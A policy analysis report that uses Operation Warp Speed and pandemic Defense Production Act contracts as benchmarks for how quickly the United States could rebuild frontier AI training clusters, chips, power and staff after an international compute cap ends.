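American production also grew slowly because the government had not tried to buy vaccine for the rest of the world. By March 2021 the government expected enough supply to open vaccination to every adult by 1 May. Pfizer and Moderna had plenty of foreign customers but little reason to build factories just to serve them sooner.

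The US government could have paid for extra capacity in 2021, as it had in 2020. In July 2021 it ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for poorer countries at a cost of $3.5 billion, but the contract apparently did not require Pfizer to expand, so the order joined the queue. That November, the government gave up its place in line so that Moderna could supply the African Union first, which changed who got the doses but did not increase the supply. Bown suggests that officials may have feared a public outcry if they subsidized companies already making enormous profits.

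Shortages of materials would have limited any expansion, so it is hard to say how much more the American plants could have made. But the United States exported more than half of its 2021 vaccine output. It had built enough capacity for its own population, and its government had little domestic reason to pay for more.

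## How much of the speed did the program cause?

Operation Warp Speed probably did little to bring forward the first authorized vaccine, but it may have brought mass supply forward by two to seven months. A gain of that size matters a great deal in a pandemic, but it is much smaller than some descriptions of the program suggest. Other federal efforts that used similar tools in 2020 and 2021 took from about four months to three years or more.

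### The tenfold claim

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the vaccine program as a precedent for AI. The last part of its series *Compute in America* proposes "special compute zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of AI chips that need at least 5 gigawatts of power. As evidence that the government can speed things up this much, it says that developing a new drug has taken 10 years on average since 2000, while the first COVID-19 vaccine took nine months, "thanks to Operation Warp Speed".

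Ten years is about 13 times nine months. But this compares an emergency authorization for a vaccine with ordinary approvals of new drugs in general. The ratio shrinks with closer comparisons:

| Comparison | Usual time | COVID-19 vaccine | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, first human tests to approval (the institute's figures) | 10 years | 9 months | 13 |
| Infectious-disease drugs and vaccines, human trials | 7.3 years | 9 months | 10 |
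| The same, but counting to Pfizer's full license in August 2021 | 7.3 years | 17 months | 5 |
| Mumps vaccine, whole development | 4 years | 11 months | 4 |

These ratios compare 2020 with normal times, and the program was only one of the differences, so they don't measure the program's effect. The nine months run roughly from the first volunteer's injection in March to the first authorization in December, and the government announced the program two months into that period.

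### What was already in place

Scientists had done much of the work behind the vaccines before the pandemic. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who supported the program from the beginning, argues in *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) that it produced no scientific discoveries. The key ideas behind messenger RNA vaccines came from decades of research funded by governments, universities and private investors in companies such as Moderna and BioNTech. BioNTech had hired Katalin Karikó, a leading mRNA researcher, when she could not get university or government funding.

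Researchers also had a head start on the virus. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, a conference draft by D'Souza and Snyder, lists the earlier epidemic of SARS, which a related coronavirus causes, among the things the program depended on. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health finalized their vaccine's sequence two days after the virus's genome was released. They could hardly have done this without already knowing which part of the virus to target. Other companies adapted older products. Johnson & Johnson used the same modified virus as in its Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi used the technology behind one of its flu vaccines, according to GAO.

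The companies' staff were also unusually motivated. Tabarrok writes that many people at Pfizer and Moderna felt this was the key moment of their lives, and he warns against expecting the same effort in more normal times.

He also thinks the country was lucky. D'Souza and Snyder estimate the odds using a model built by Ahuja and colleagues. The four most promising vaccine candidates each had about a 29 percent chance of success. If their results had been independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 75 percent, but three of the four used the same technology, which lowers the estimate to 63 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine was less likely to succeed by itself. Even a well-chosen set of four would have failed completely about one time in three. The program's six candidates had better odds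 than four, but all six could still have failed.

### The first vaccine

The first vaccine authorized, Pfizer's, was also the one that depended least on the program. The US government paid Pfizer nothing until it delivered authorized doses. Britain authorized the vaccine nine days before the FDA did, and Canada two days before, so patients could get it without waiting for an American decision. But the British and Canadian regulators relied on the same trial as the FDA, so these dates do not show how fast Pfizer would have moved without the US government.

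Pfizer may still have benefited indirectly. A guaranteed American order presumably made early investment easier to justify, and the FDA's guidance on faster development was available to every company. But its competitors' priority ratings may have made it harder for Pfizer to get materials. Without the program, the first authorization would probably have come within a few weeks of its actual date.

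BioNTech, Pfizer's partner on the first vaccine, received public money in Europe, much as Moderna received money from HHS. That vaccine is therefore a reason to give the American program less credit, but it does not show that public money was unnecessary or that paying companies upfront is ineffective.

### What the program added

The program's supporters have a better case on total supply, which mattered because one early vaccine would not have been enough. Tabarrok credits the program with ordering doses in advance, letting trial phases overlap, paying for large trials and building factories early. He writes that these steps saved months or even years but does not calculate how many. His list includes changes to FDA rules, so he credits the wider federal response as well as the program's contracts.

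The other five companies all took federal money before they had an authorized product. The program's effect is clearest for Moderna, which was new to commercial manufacturing and relied heavily on federal money. Without Moderna's doses, American plants would have supplied only Pfizer's 48 million by the end of February 2021, less than half the actual total.

A rough calculation shows what that would have meant for the timetable. The two companies together released about 24 million doses a week from late February. Suppose that Pfizer made half of these and that Moderna had supplied nothing at all. Counting from the end of February,

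weeks until 200 million doses = (200 million − 48 million) ÷ 12 million per week ≈ 12.7

Without the program, the country would have reached 200 million doses in late May instead of late March, and 100 million about one month later than it did. The delays could have been shorter, because Moderna would probably have made some vaccine with private money and Pfizer's output might have kept growing. They could also have been longer, because other governments would have competed harder for Pfizer's doses.

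The higher figure of seven months is the most Moderna could have gained by expanding production during its trials. It is a generous estimate of the time gained for the national supply, because Pfizer expanded its production early at its own expense.

The United States reached 200 million doses a little over 14 months after the virus's genome was published. Without the program, it would have taken an estimated two to seven months longer, or about 16 to 21 months in total. That means the program made mass supply roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast.

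Published estimates of lives saved measure something different. D’Souza and Snyder cite Gupta and colleagues (2021) for an estimate that the vaccines saved 140,000 American lives within six months and brought nearly $2 trillion in economic benefits. That is the effect of having vaccines, and the program deserves credit only for making them available sooner or in larger numbers. Spread evenly, 140,000 lives in six months is about 23,000 a month, so a gain of two months would account for about 47,000. (The real benefits were not spread evenly, since few people had received a shot in the first weeks.)

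The program could easily have been worth its cost even if it saved very little time. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the country $26 billion a day. At that rate, ending the losses about a day sooner would have covered the $29.8 billion the government had obligated by September 2021. The program's excellent return is therefore weak evidence of how many months its tools would save elsewhere.

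### Ventilators

Federal agencies used some of the same tools for other medical supplies. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) identifies 43 contracts and agreements between March and September 2020, initially worth about $3.9 billion. Twenty-five were contracts with priority ratings, and the other 18 gave companies money to expand production in the United States.

Most of the money went to ventilators. HHS placed ratings on nine contracts for about 181,000 of them, at an initial cost of $2.3 billion. Nearly 80,000 were to come from two partnerships between ventilator makers and car companies with idle capacity. General Electric worked with Ford, and Ventec worked with General Motors.

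The ventilator contracts set short deadlines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, HHS announced the General Motors contract on 8 April, with 6,132 ventilators due by 1 June and 30,000 by August. Philips, an established manufacturer, had to deliver 2,500 by the end of May and 43,000 by December.

Even so, most of the machines would have come too late for a shortage in the spring. These two contracts were worth about $1.1 billion, but they called for fewer than 9,000 ventilators by the beginning of June. Demand later fell, and HHS reduced its orders under two of the nine contracts.

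It is unclear how many of the 181,000 ventilators had arrived by the end of September. GAO's summary cites officials who said that nearly all had, but in the main text an official says only that the majority had. The second account is safer, since Philips had until December to deliver almost a quarter of the total. Either way, manufacturers delivered a large number of complex machines within six months by making a product they already understood in existing factories.

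### Respirators and gloves

Hospitals needed far more respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) than American factories could make. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) placed priority ratings on orders for about 889 million, costing $624 million. By 10 September 2020, FEMA had received 166.5 million of the respirators it had ordered, but it did not expect national supply to catch up with demand until January 2021.

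American production of respirators rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021, according to GAO. That exceeded estimated demand, 14 months after the shortage began. Four federally funded projects added a little over 50 million a month, about a fifth of the increase. Most of the rest apparently came from manufacturers' own investments, although large government orders may have encouraged them.

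GAO interviewed representatives of six companies that received expansion money. Five said the money had let their companies expand faster than they could have by themselves, and three said their companies would not have invested at all without it. The sample is small and the companies had an interest in praising the funding, but the answers suggest that it caused some investments and only sped up others.

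Medical gloves took much longer because the United States had almost no factories making nitrile gloves, the type in shortest supply. Between May and September 2021, federal agencies agreed to fund ten projects for gloves and their raw materials. Some required new plants, and the government expected them to reach full output by September 2024, about three years after the last agreements.

Slow projects were common. By September 2021, the government had invested $3.1 billion in 60 projects to expand medical production. Companies had finished 19, and the Defense Department expected 29 more to finish within the next year and the remaining 12 by September 2024.

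HHS's inexperience with priority ratings may also have caused some delay. Only three of its 20 contracting officers had used the ratings before the pandemic, and the department had no formal training in them. In a 2019 exercise simulating a flu-like outbreak, participants were unsure how the Defense Production Act applied to medical shortages. HHS had not acted on the resulting recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

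The effect of the priority ratings is hard to judge because the records are poor. GAO found that the federal contract database listed only four of the 25 rated contracts as rated. It concluded in November 2020 that much was still unknown about how well the Defense Production Act was working.

### Choosing a benchmark because it succeeded

People cite Operation Warp Speed as a model because it succeeded, which makes it a misleading guide to what the same tools usually achieve. Suppose four equally well-run programs finish in 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, and the differences are entirely due to luck. Someone who studies only the fastest will expect the next program to take 6 months, but the average is 15.

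The program's own vaccines show the problem. All six companies had federal contracts worth at least $1 billion, and all six eventually had priority ratings. Two received authorization about seven months after the program's announcement, and a third after more than nine. The other three still had no American authorization after 19 months. Anyone who takes the first two as typical is ignoring most of the program. (Two of the other three vaccines did receive authorization abroad or later in the United States, so the record is better than these dates suggest.)

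The choice of goal can also make a program look more successful. The Institute for Progress's *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* describes the target as at least one safe and effective vaccine, ready for mass production and national distribution by the end of 2020. The program met that target but fell far behind its original schedule for doses.

The institute's case for compute zones cites the vaccine program alongside another success, China's construction of 25 gigawatts of nuclear capacity between 2014 and 2019. These two examples show that very fast projects are possible, which is the institute's immediate point, but they don't show how long the next one is likely to take.

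Choosing Warp Speed as a benchmark because it succeeded is less of a problem if the next project shares the conditions that made it succeed. Tabarrok names four: the science is already known, the government can lift rules that slow the work, the benefits to society far exceed the companies' profits, and the people involved are already motivated. He thinks enthusiasm for copying the program is overblown. His own suggestion for a similar project, protecting the electrical grid from solar storms, meets only the first three conditions.

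Other supporters would apply the model more widely. Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) suggests using the model to develop ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. For Alzheimer's disease, where companies already have commercial reasons to invest, it recommends borrowing only some elements, such as pull funding and faster trials. These are proposals, so they are not yet evidence of how often the model works.

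The table compares the vaccine program with the other cases from the pandemic. Some of the times are deadlines or forecasts, which may be too optimistic.

| Case | Starting position | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors ventilators | Experienced partner, idle car-making capacity | 30,000 due by August 2020 | About 4 months (deadline) |
| All rated ventilator contracts | Mostly established manufacturers | Majority of units delivered by September 2020 | About 6 months |
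| First two vaccines | Human trials under way | Authorization in December 2020 | 7 months |
| Vaccine supply | Factories to convert | 200 million doses by late March 2021 | 10 months |
| Respirators | Established industry, too small | Production exceeded demand by May 2021 | 14 months |
| Three other vaccines | Early development | No US authorization by January 2022 | More than 19 months |
| Nitrile gloves | Almost no domestic industry | Full output by September 2024 | 3 years or more (forecast) |

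These cases support a range of about four months to three years or more. The fastest results came where companies already knew how to make the product and had factories they could convert. Meeting national demand took 10 to 14 months even with an established industry, and starting an industry almost from nothing took years. The cases are too few and too different to give a reliable average, but a planner who knew only that the government would use these tools should expect results to take longer than the seven months to the first vaccine.

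## What would have to be reassembled, and how long does each part take?

Rebuilding frontier training capacity could take anywhere from a few weeks to more than ten years, depending mainly on how the cap had affected the chips and the factories that make them. Clusters that were still intact could probably resume within weeks. Reinstalling stored chips would take roughly two to five months. Replacing chips that no longer existed would take at least about eight months, and finding new power for them could take years. If the chip factories had closed too, the work might take a decade.

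The pandemic projects followed a similar pattern, with ventilators taking months and gloves taking years.

### Four starting states

The table defines four starting states. All of them assume that the agreement has ended and that the United States is resuming openly.

| State | Chips | Buildings and power | Chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Still in their clusters, but idle or limited to permitted work | In place | Running |
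| B | In monitored storage or spread over many sites | In place | Running |
| C | Destroyed or sent abroad | May have gone to other users | Running |
| D | Destroyed or sent abroad | May have gone to other users | Closed, along with the packaging lines |

State A is closest to what people have proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building AI far smarter than humans before it is safe. The United States and China would lead a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Large data centers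 could stay where they are, under private ownership, and keep running existing models. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

State B would follow from a strict limit on how much computing power one site can hold. The MIRI draft goes partway toward State B. It would require owners to move chips out of any building that inspectors could not secure, and the commentary suggests that members could put key equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it if a member withdrew.

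Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips (state C) and closing the factories as well (state D). Either would give other countries more time to react to a violation. But they thought inspectors could monitor the chips well enough, and doubted the extra time was worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

How the agreement ends also affects the starting state. If it collapsed, or if all its members ended it together, the United States would start from state A. But a country that withdrew under the draft's rules would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The remaining members would normally refuse to sell it new chips. An American government that followed these rules would start close to state D, even if the factories in Taiwan were still running.

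In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests gentler terms. The cap would last for a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify when development could safely resume, and a country that wanted to leave early would give four months' notice. Finke points out that companies expecting a cap to expire could prepare beforehand. If they did, some of the reassembly would be finished before it officially began.

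The starting state can change during the cap too. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how a verified pause might work, computing power keeps growing even while every country complies. The United States could therefore leave state A with more hardware than it started with. A long cap without replacement chips would have the opposite effect, because AI chips typically last only a few years. After a decade, the clusters might still be standing but useless for frontier training, which would in effect be state C.

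### What an intact cluster could do

The largest AI data center in the world in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks data centers with satellite images and permits, estimates in its profile *Colossus 2* that the site's chips have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s.

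At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 minutes. The earlier example of a frontier run, which took 100,000 chips 100 days, would take about nine days if the software worked equally well on the larger cluster. In state A, then, nearly all the hardware a country needs is ready on the first day.

Limits on chip connections and remote kill switches could still slow a restart. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the MIRI draft would let inspectors limit their speed. If inspectors had done this by replacing the cables, technicians would have to reinstall fast ones. The draft's commentary also mentions kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. If China used them as the United States resumed training, state A would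 become state C almost immediately.

The two countries would be in different positions in State A, because one can be well ahead even if both restart equally fast. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the nine-day run would take more than four months there. China has other data centers, so this comparison doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

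### The parts and who makes them

An accelerator is the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. It works with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor quickly. In advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers, and fast networks join thousands of servers into a cluster.

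Very few companies can make the chips. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors those chips use. Most AI chips probably come from two or three of TSMC's plants. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. China's own emerging supply chain already makes some notable AI chips.

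The next table lists each part and the most recent figure available for how long it takes. The figures for transformers, new turbines and large buildings date from 2025, and those for rented turbines come from the construction of Colossus 2. The chip figure is an estimate, explained below.

| Part | Main suppliers | Time to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia (United States) designs them, TSMC (Taiwan) makes them | 8–16 months for a cluster the size of Colossus 2 (estimate) |
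| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Included in the chip estimate |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC (Taiwan) | Included in the chip estimate |
| Servers and networks | Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Nvidia (United States), Lenovo (China) | 2–5 months to install |
| Buildings and cooling | Construction companies in the United States | Up to 2 years for a gigawatt site |
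| Transformers and circuit breakers | American factories and imports | About 3 years from American factories |
| Power generation | GE Vernova (United States) and others | About 3 months for rented turbines, 5 years or more for some new ones |
| Software and model weights | AI companies | Hours to copy, if someone has kept them |
| Experienced staff | AI and chip companies | Depends on the length of the cap |

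These times come from a boom in which many companies are ordering the same equipment. A cap would probably shorten the queues, since companies wouldn't need new transformers for frontier clusters they weren't allowed to use. But suppliers that lost those customers might close production lines, and companies would all start ordering again at once when the cap ended.

### How long would new chips take?

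In state C, the time needed to replace the chips depends on how many the factories are allowed to make during the cap. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China limit production to replacements for aging chips and a modest expansion. The wait for a new cluster would then be roughly

months = manufacturing time + chips needed ÷ (monthly world output × share available)

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of OpenAI's planned data centers. If chips last four years, replacing that stock takes 5 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 417,000 a month. Suppose also that it takes five months to turn a blank wafer into a working server. Both the five months and the four-year lifespan are assumptions. For a cluster the size of Colossus 2, the wait would be:

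| Share of world output going to the cluster | Months of output needed | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.7 | About 8 months |
| Half | 5.3 | About 10 months |
| A quarter | 10.7 | About 16 months |

An American company would be unlikely to get all of the world's chip output, because hospitals, banks and other permitted users would also need replacements, and other countries might be rebuilding their own clusters at the same time.

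But the cluster might not need to be that large. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by two-thirds each year as methods improved. If that continued for two years under a cap, a developer could match the old frontier with a ninth of the chips. At half of world output, the wait would fall from about 10 months to between 5 and 6, and nearly all of the remaining wait would be manufacturing time. To prevent this kind of progress, the MIRI draft would restrict research on better methods. Even if fewer chips were enough, a company competing with others would probably want as many as it could get.

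Rebuilding would take much longer in State D, because every new accelerator depends on factories that have closed. Scher and colleagues write that if countries decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, building the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more. This is a rough judgment, and the time would depend on how thoroughly the factories had closed. A plant with its machines still in place should restart much sooner than one that has to order new machines from ASML, which might have stopped making them.

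### Colossus and Colossus 2

xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The AI news site gentic.news reports that it took 122 days from the start of construction to the first training run in July 2024, with 100,000 H100s. Finke also gives about four months as the record for a frontier data center.

xAI saved time by starting with an existing building and arranging its own electricity. The local utility could not connect a 250-megawatt campus soon enough, so the company ran gas turbines at first and built its own substation. The substation took 97 days, compared with the utility's normal schedule of 12 to 18 months, according to the newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything*.

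Colossus 2 also began with an existing building, but it is much larger and needed more buildings. The dates and power figures in the next table are Epoch's estimates. "IT power" is the electricity available to the computing equipment, not counting cooling and other building systems.

| Date | Progress at Colossus 2 | IT power | Days since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Feb 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
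| 19 Oct 2025 | First cluster online, about 110,000 chips | 239 MW | 233 |
| 6 April 2026 | Second cluster online, about 110,000 more | 490 MW | 402 |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 more chips online | 946 MW | 472 |
| 25 Feb 2027 | Third building complete (projected) | 1,531 MW | 727 |

The last expansion suggests how quickly an experienced company can install chips when it has the space and electricity. Between April and June, xAI brought about 220,000 chips into use in 70 days, although some of the work had probably started earlier. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between finishing a building's roof and starting operation, which covers the interior work, the server racks and the networks. In state B the interior work is already done, so two to five months seems a reasonable range for reinstalling stored chips, provided the chips still work and someone has kept their servers and cables.

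Power was probably the last major part of the first cluster to be ready. In July 2025, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from the data center, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. State regulators let the company run gas turbines there for a year without a permit. In satellite images from 8 September, the data center already had enough chillers for about 200 megawatts, but the turbines were not fully connected. By 19 October, they appeared to be fully connected. Powering the first cluster therefore took about three months from the purchase of the plant, although satellite images can't show whether the servers were ready earlier.

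### A Stargate site

OpenAI's largest planned cluster is in Abilene, Texas. It is part of Stargate, a group of data centers that OpenAI is developing with other companies, and each of the site's eight buildings holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Only about 200 megawatts were in operation on 22 April 2026, so Epoch AI moved the expected date for reaching 600 megawatts from 1 April to late May, and the date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site had 824 megawatts of IT power by 1 November, roughly four times the capacity of a little over six months earlier.

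One of the Stargate sites that started later was expected to take more than two and a half years to build from the ground up. In March 2026, workers were laying foundations for the first building at the 1.4-gigawatt campus in Saline Township, Michigan, and Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be complete in the last quarter of 2028. Another later site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory for AI servers and other data center equipment.

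Colossus, like Operation Warp Speed, is a poor benchmark because people cite it for being unusually fast. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Colossus's 122-day record applies to a company that already has a suitable building and can get power and chips right away.

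### Why power can take longer than chips

A new site that depends on the electrical grid can wait much longer for power than for chips. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report by the company that makes the Claude models, gives these American figures:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt data center | Up to 2 years |
| Getting transformers and circuit breakers from American factories | About 3 years |
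| Getting a utility's approval to connect a new power plant | 4–6 years |
| Completing a new transmission line | More than 10 years |

Anthropic wants the government to make building easier, so it has an interest in stressing the delays, but the last two figures come from outside studies. Permits and approvals take up much of the time, and most must come before construction. A site near an existing power plant or a strong part of the grid can avoid some of the steps.

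Generating power on site is the main way around the grid, and xAI powered Colossus 2 this way. By mid-May 2026, the Southaven plant had about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity from an estimated 59 turbines, according to the energy-project tracker Cleanview. Most of the turbines were small, with an average capacity of about 22 megawatts, and some were on trailers. At that point, the data center still had no electricity from the local utility.

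Buying large new turbines is much slower. In 2025, the Institute for Progress cited a report that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had sold out beyond 2030. xAI avoided that queue partly by renting. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that about 400 of the 600 megawatts owned by the rental company Solaris were already serving xAI, which also accounted for two-thirds of Solaris's 1,700-megawatt order book. A second developer trying to rent would have found far fewer turbines available, and several developers restarting at once after a cap would compete for them.

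Temporary turbines may also need a permanent replacement. xAI says regulators took more than seven months to review the permit for its permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant in Southaven.

An idle data center might lose its power supply during a cap. A company is unlikely to pay for rented turbines for years while its chips sit unused, and a utility with other customers waiting may not hold a gigawatt in reserve. States A and B assume someone has kept the power available. This is most likely if the cap lets the chips keep running existing models, because the site then earns money and needs the electricity.

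### Software and staff

Model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, are easy to preserve. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 27 minutes. The MIRI draft would let companies keep using existing models, so they would have reason to maintain the software that runs them. Training software might need more work, particularly if the chips had changed.

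Experienced people are harder to keep. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies worldwide employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". These people could find other jobs during a cap, and the MIRI draft would encourage them to. One of its precedents is a center that paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research.

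A simple calculation shows the possible loss. If 10 percent of a group of 150 left the field for good each year, then

people remaining after 5 years = 150 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 89

After ten years about 52 would remain. The 10 percent figure is invented, and high salaries might bring some people back, but they would be out of practice because the draft would prohibit large training runs and restrict research and teaching on better methods. A company's staff could run its old models for all ten years without learning how to keep a training run going on a million chips.

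Losing these skills would probably do less damage than inexperience did at the Emergent vaccine plant in Baltimore. A failed training run wastes electricity and weeks of work, but the chips are still usable. Staff can also practice on smaller runs, and existing AI models could help them write code. After a cap of a year or two, most of the teams could probably reassemble within weeks or months.

The chip industry would have a bigger problem in state D. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. Engineers stay in practice as long as the factories run, even at a reduced rate, but once the factories close, every supplier starts to lose skills, and a missing skill at any one supplier could hold up all the others.

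### Which part finishes last?

The final table lists how long each part would take for a cluster the size of Colossus 2. The times for software and staff are rough judgments. Each time covers one part alone, and the total depends on how many of the jobs can overlap. In state C, "if kept" means the owner has kept the building and its power supply.

| Part | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
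| Accelerators, memory and packaging | In place | Weeks to ship and test | 8–16 months | A decade or more |
| Servers and networks | In place, or weeks to replace slow cables | 2–5 months | 2–5 months | 2–5 months once chips exist |
| Buildings and cooling | In place | In place | None if kept, otherwise up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Transformers and generation | In place | In place | None if kept, otherwise 3 months to 5 years or more | 3 months to 5 years or more |
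| Software and model weights | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Months |
| Experienced staff | Weeks after a short cap, months after a long one | Weeks to months | Months | Years, especially in chip-making |
| **Sets the finish date** | **Staff and software** | **Servers and networks** | **Chips if power was kept, otherwise usually power** | **Chip factories** |

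## Could priority ratings speed up chips and power equipment?

Priority ratings could get one American AI project its chips or transformers months sooner, but they would do much less for the country's AI industry as a whole. American companies already buy much of this equipment, so a rating would often just move one of them ahead of another. Many of the factories are abroad, where an American rating has no legal force. Ratings would matter most in state C, when the old chips are gone but the chip factories are still running. They would matter less in state A, when the cluster is intact and needs little new equipment, or in state D, when the factories are closed and can't fill orders.

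Congress had also been extending the law behind the ratings for only short periods. It lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and its main powers were due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

### Who can rate an order

The Department of Commerce runs the priority rating system for chips, transformers and most other industrial goods under part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It works much like the system for medical goods.

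A company cannot rate its own orders. The Department of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must decide that a program promotes the national defense, and an agency authorized by Commerce can then rate contracts for it. The Department of Energy has a parallel system for electricity and fuel. In September 2026, President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use some of the Defense Production Act's energy powers independently, as Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

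Ratings are routine in military purchasing. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* cites a GAO count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or about 1,000 a day. An AI project with an ordinary DO rating would go ahead of commercial customers but have no advantage over the many military orders with the same rating. A DX rating would also put it ahead of most weapons programs, and the Defense Department might well object.

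### Can a training run count as national defense?

The Act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. AI isn't on the list, but the list is very broad. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control".

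A cluster built for the military would almost certainly qualify for a priority rating. In its 2027 defense budget, the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress provided the money, the Defense Department could rate the construction contracts. The chips and transformers would become part of the building, so the contractor could put the rating on its orders for them.

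A private cluster would need some connection to a government contract to qualify for a priority rating. The government could buy computing time from the company that owns the cluster, but the chips would be the company's own equipment. As in the vaccine program, the company would need separate permission to use a rating for such equipment. If the government reserved only a fifth of the cluster, the company would also have trouble justifying a rating for the rest.

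Renting chips that are already running could be much faster. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government's power to go to the front of the queue for an existing product is well established, and that agencies regularly use it for software and IT services. In state A, a rated order could require a cloud company to give a training project chips that were running existing models for other customers. This would help only if the company had enough chips in one place, with fast connections between them. A company that wanted to train its own model could switch these chips to training without a rated order.

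### What happens when the Act lapses

Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act, and since 2025 it has done so for a few months at a time.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the Act lapsed | |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defense law extended it | 30 September 2026 |
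| Early September 2026 | A government funding law extended it | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its 2026 update document the two extensions in 2025. For the latest extension, The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the programs that the funding law extended, and the draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the December date.

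In mid-November, Congress had no settled plan for a longer renewal. It could have included one in the annual defense bill, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. Representative French Hill had proposed a five-year extension in an amendment to the House version.

A lapse mainly stops new ratings. According to Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing contract. Companies must still carry out the rated contracts they already have, and their protection from claims for damages never expires.

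Agencies may also be able to keep placing rated orders during a lapse. Many federal contracts set general terms and let an agency order what it needs later. Haynes Boone thinks agencies can arguably place new rated orders under such a contract if they rated it before the lapse. A government that wanted to rebuild quickly after a cap could therefore sign rated contracts of this kind for chips and power equipment in advance. Without them, a restart that began during a lapse would have to wait for Congress to act, which took about six weeks in 2025.

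### A renewal that would narrow the power

The main proposal for a long renewal, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit when the president could use priority ratings. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

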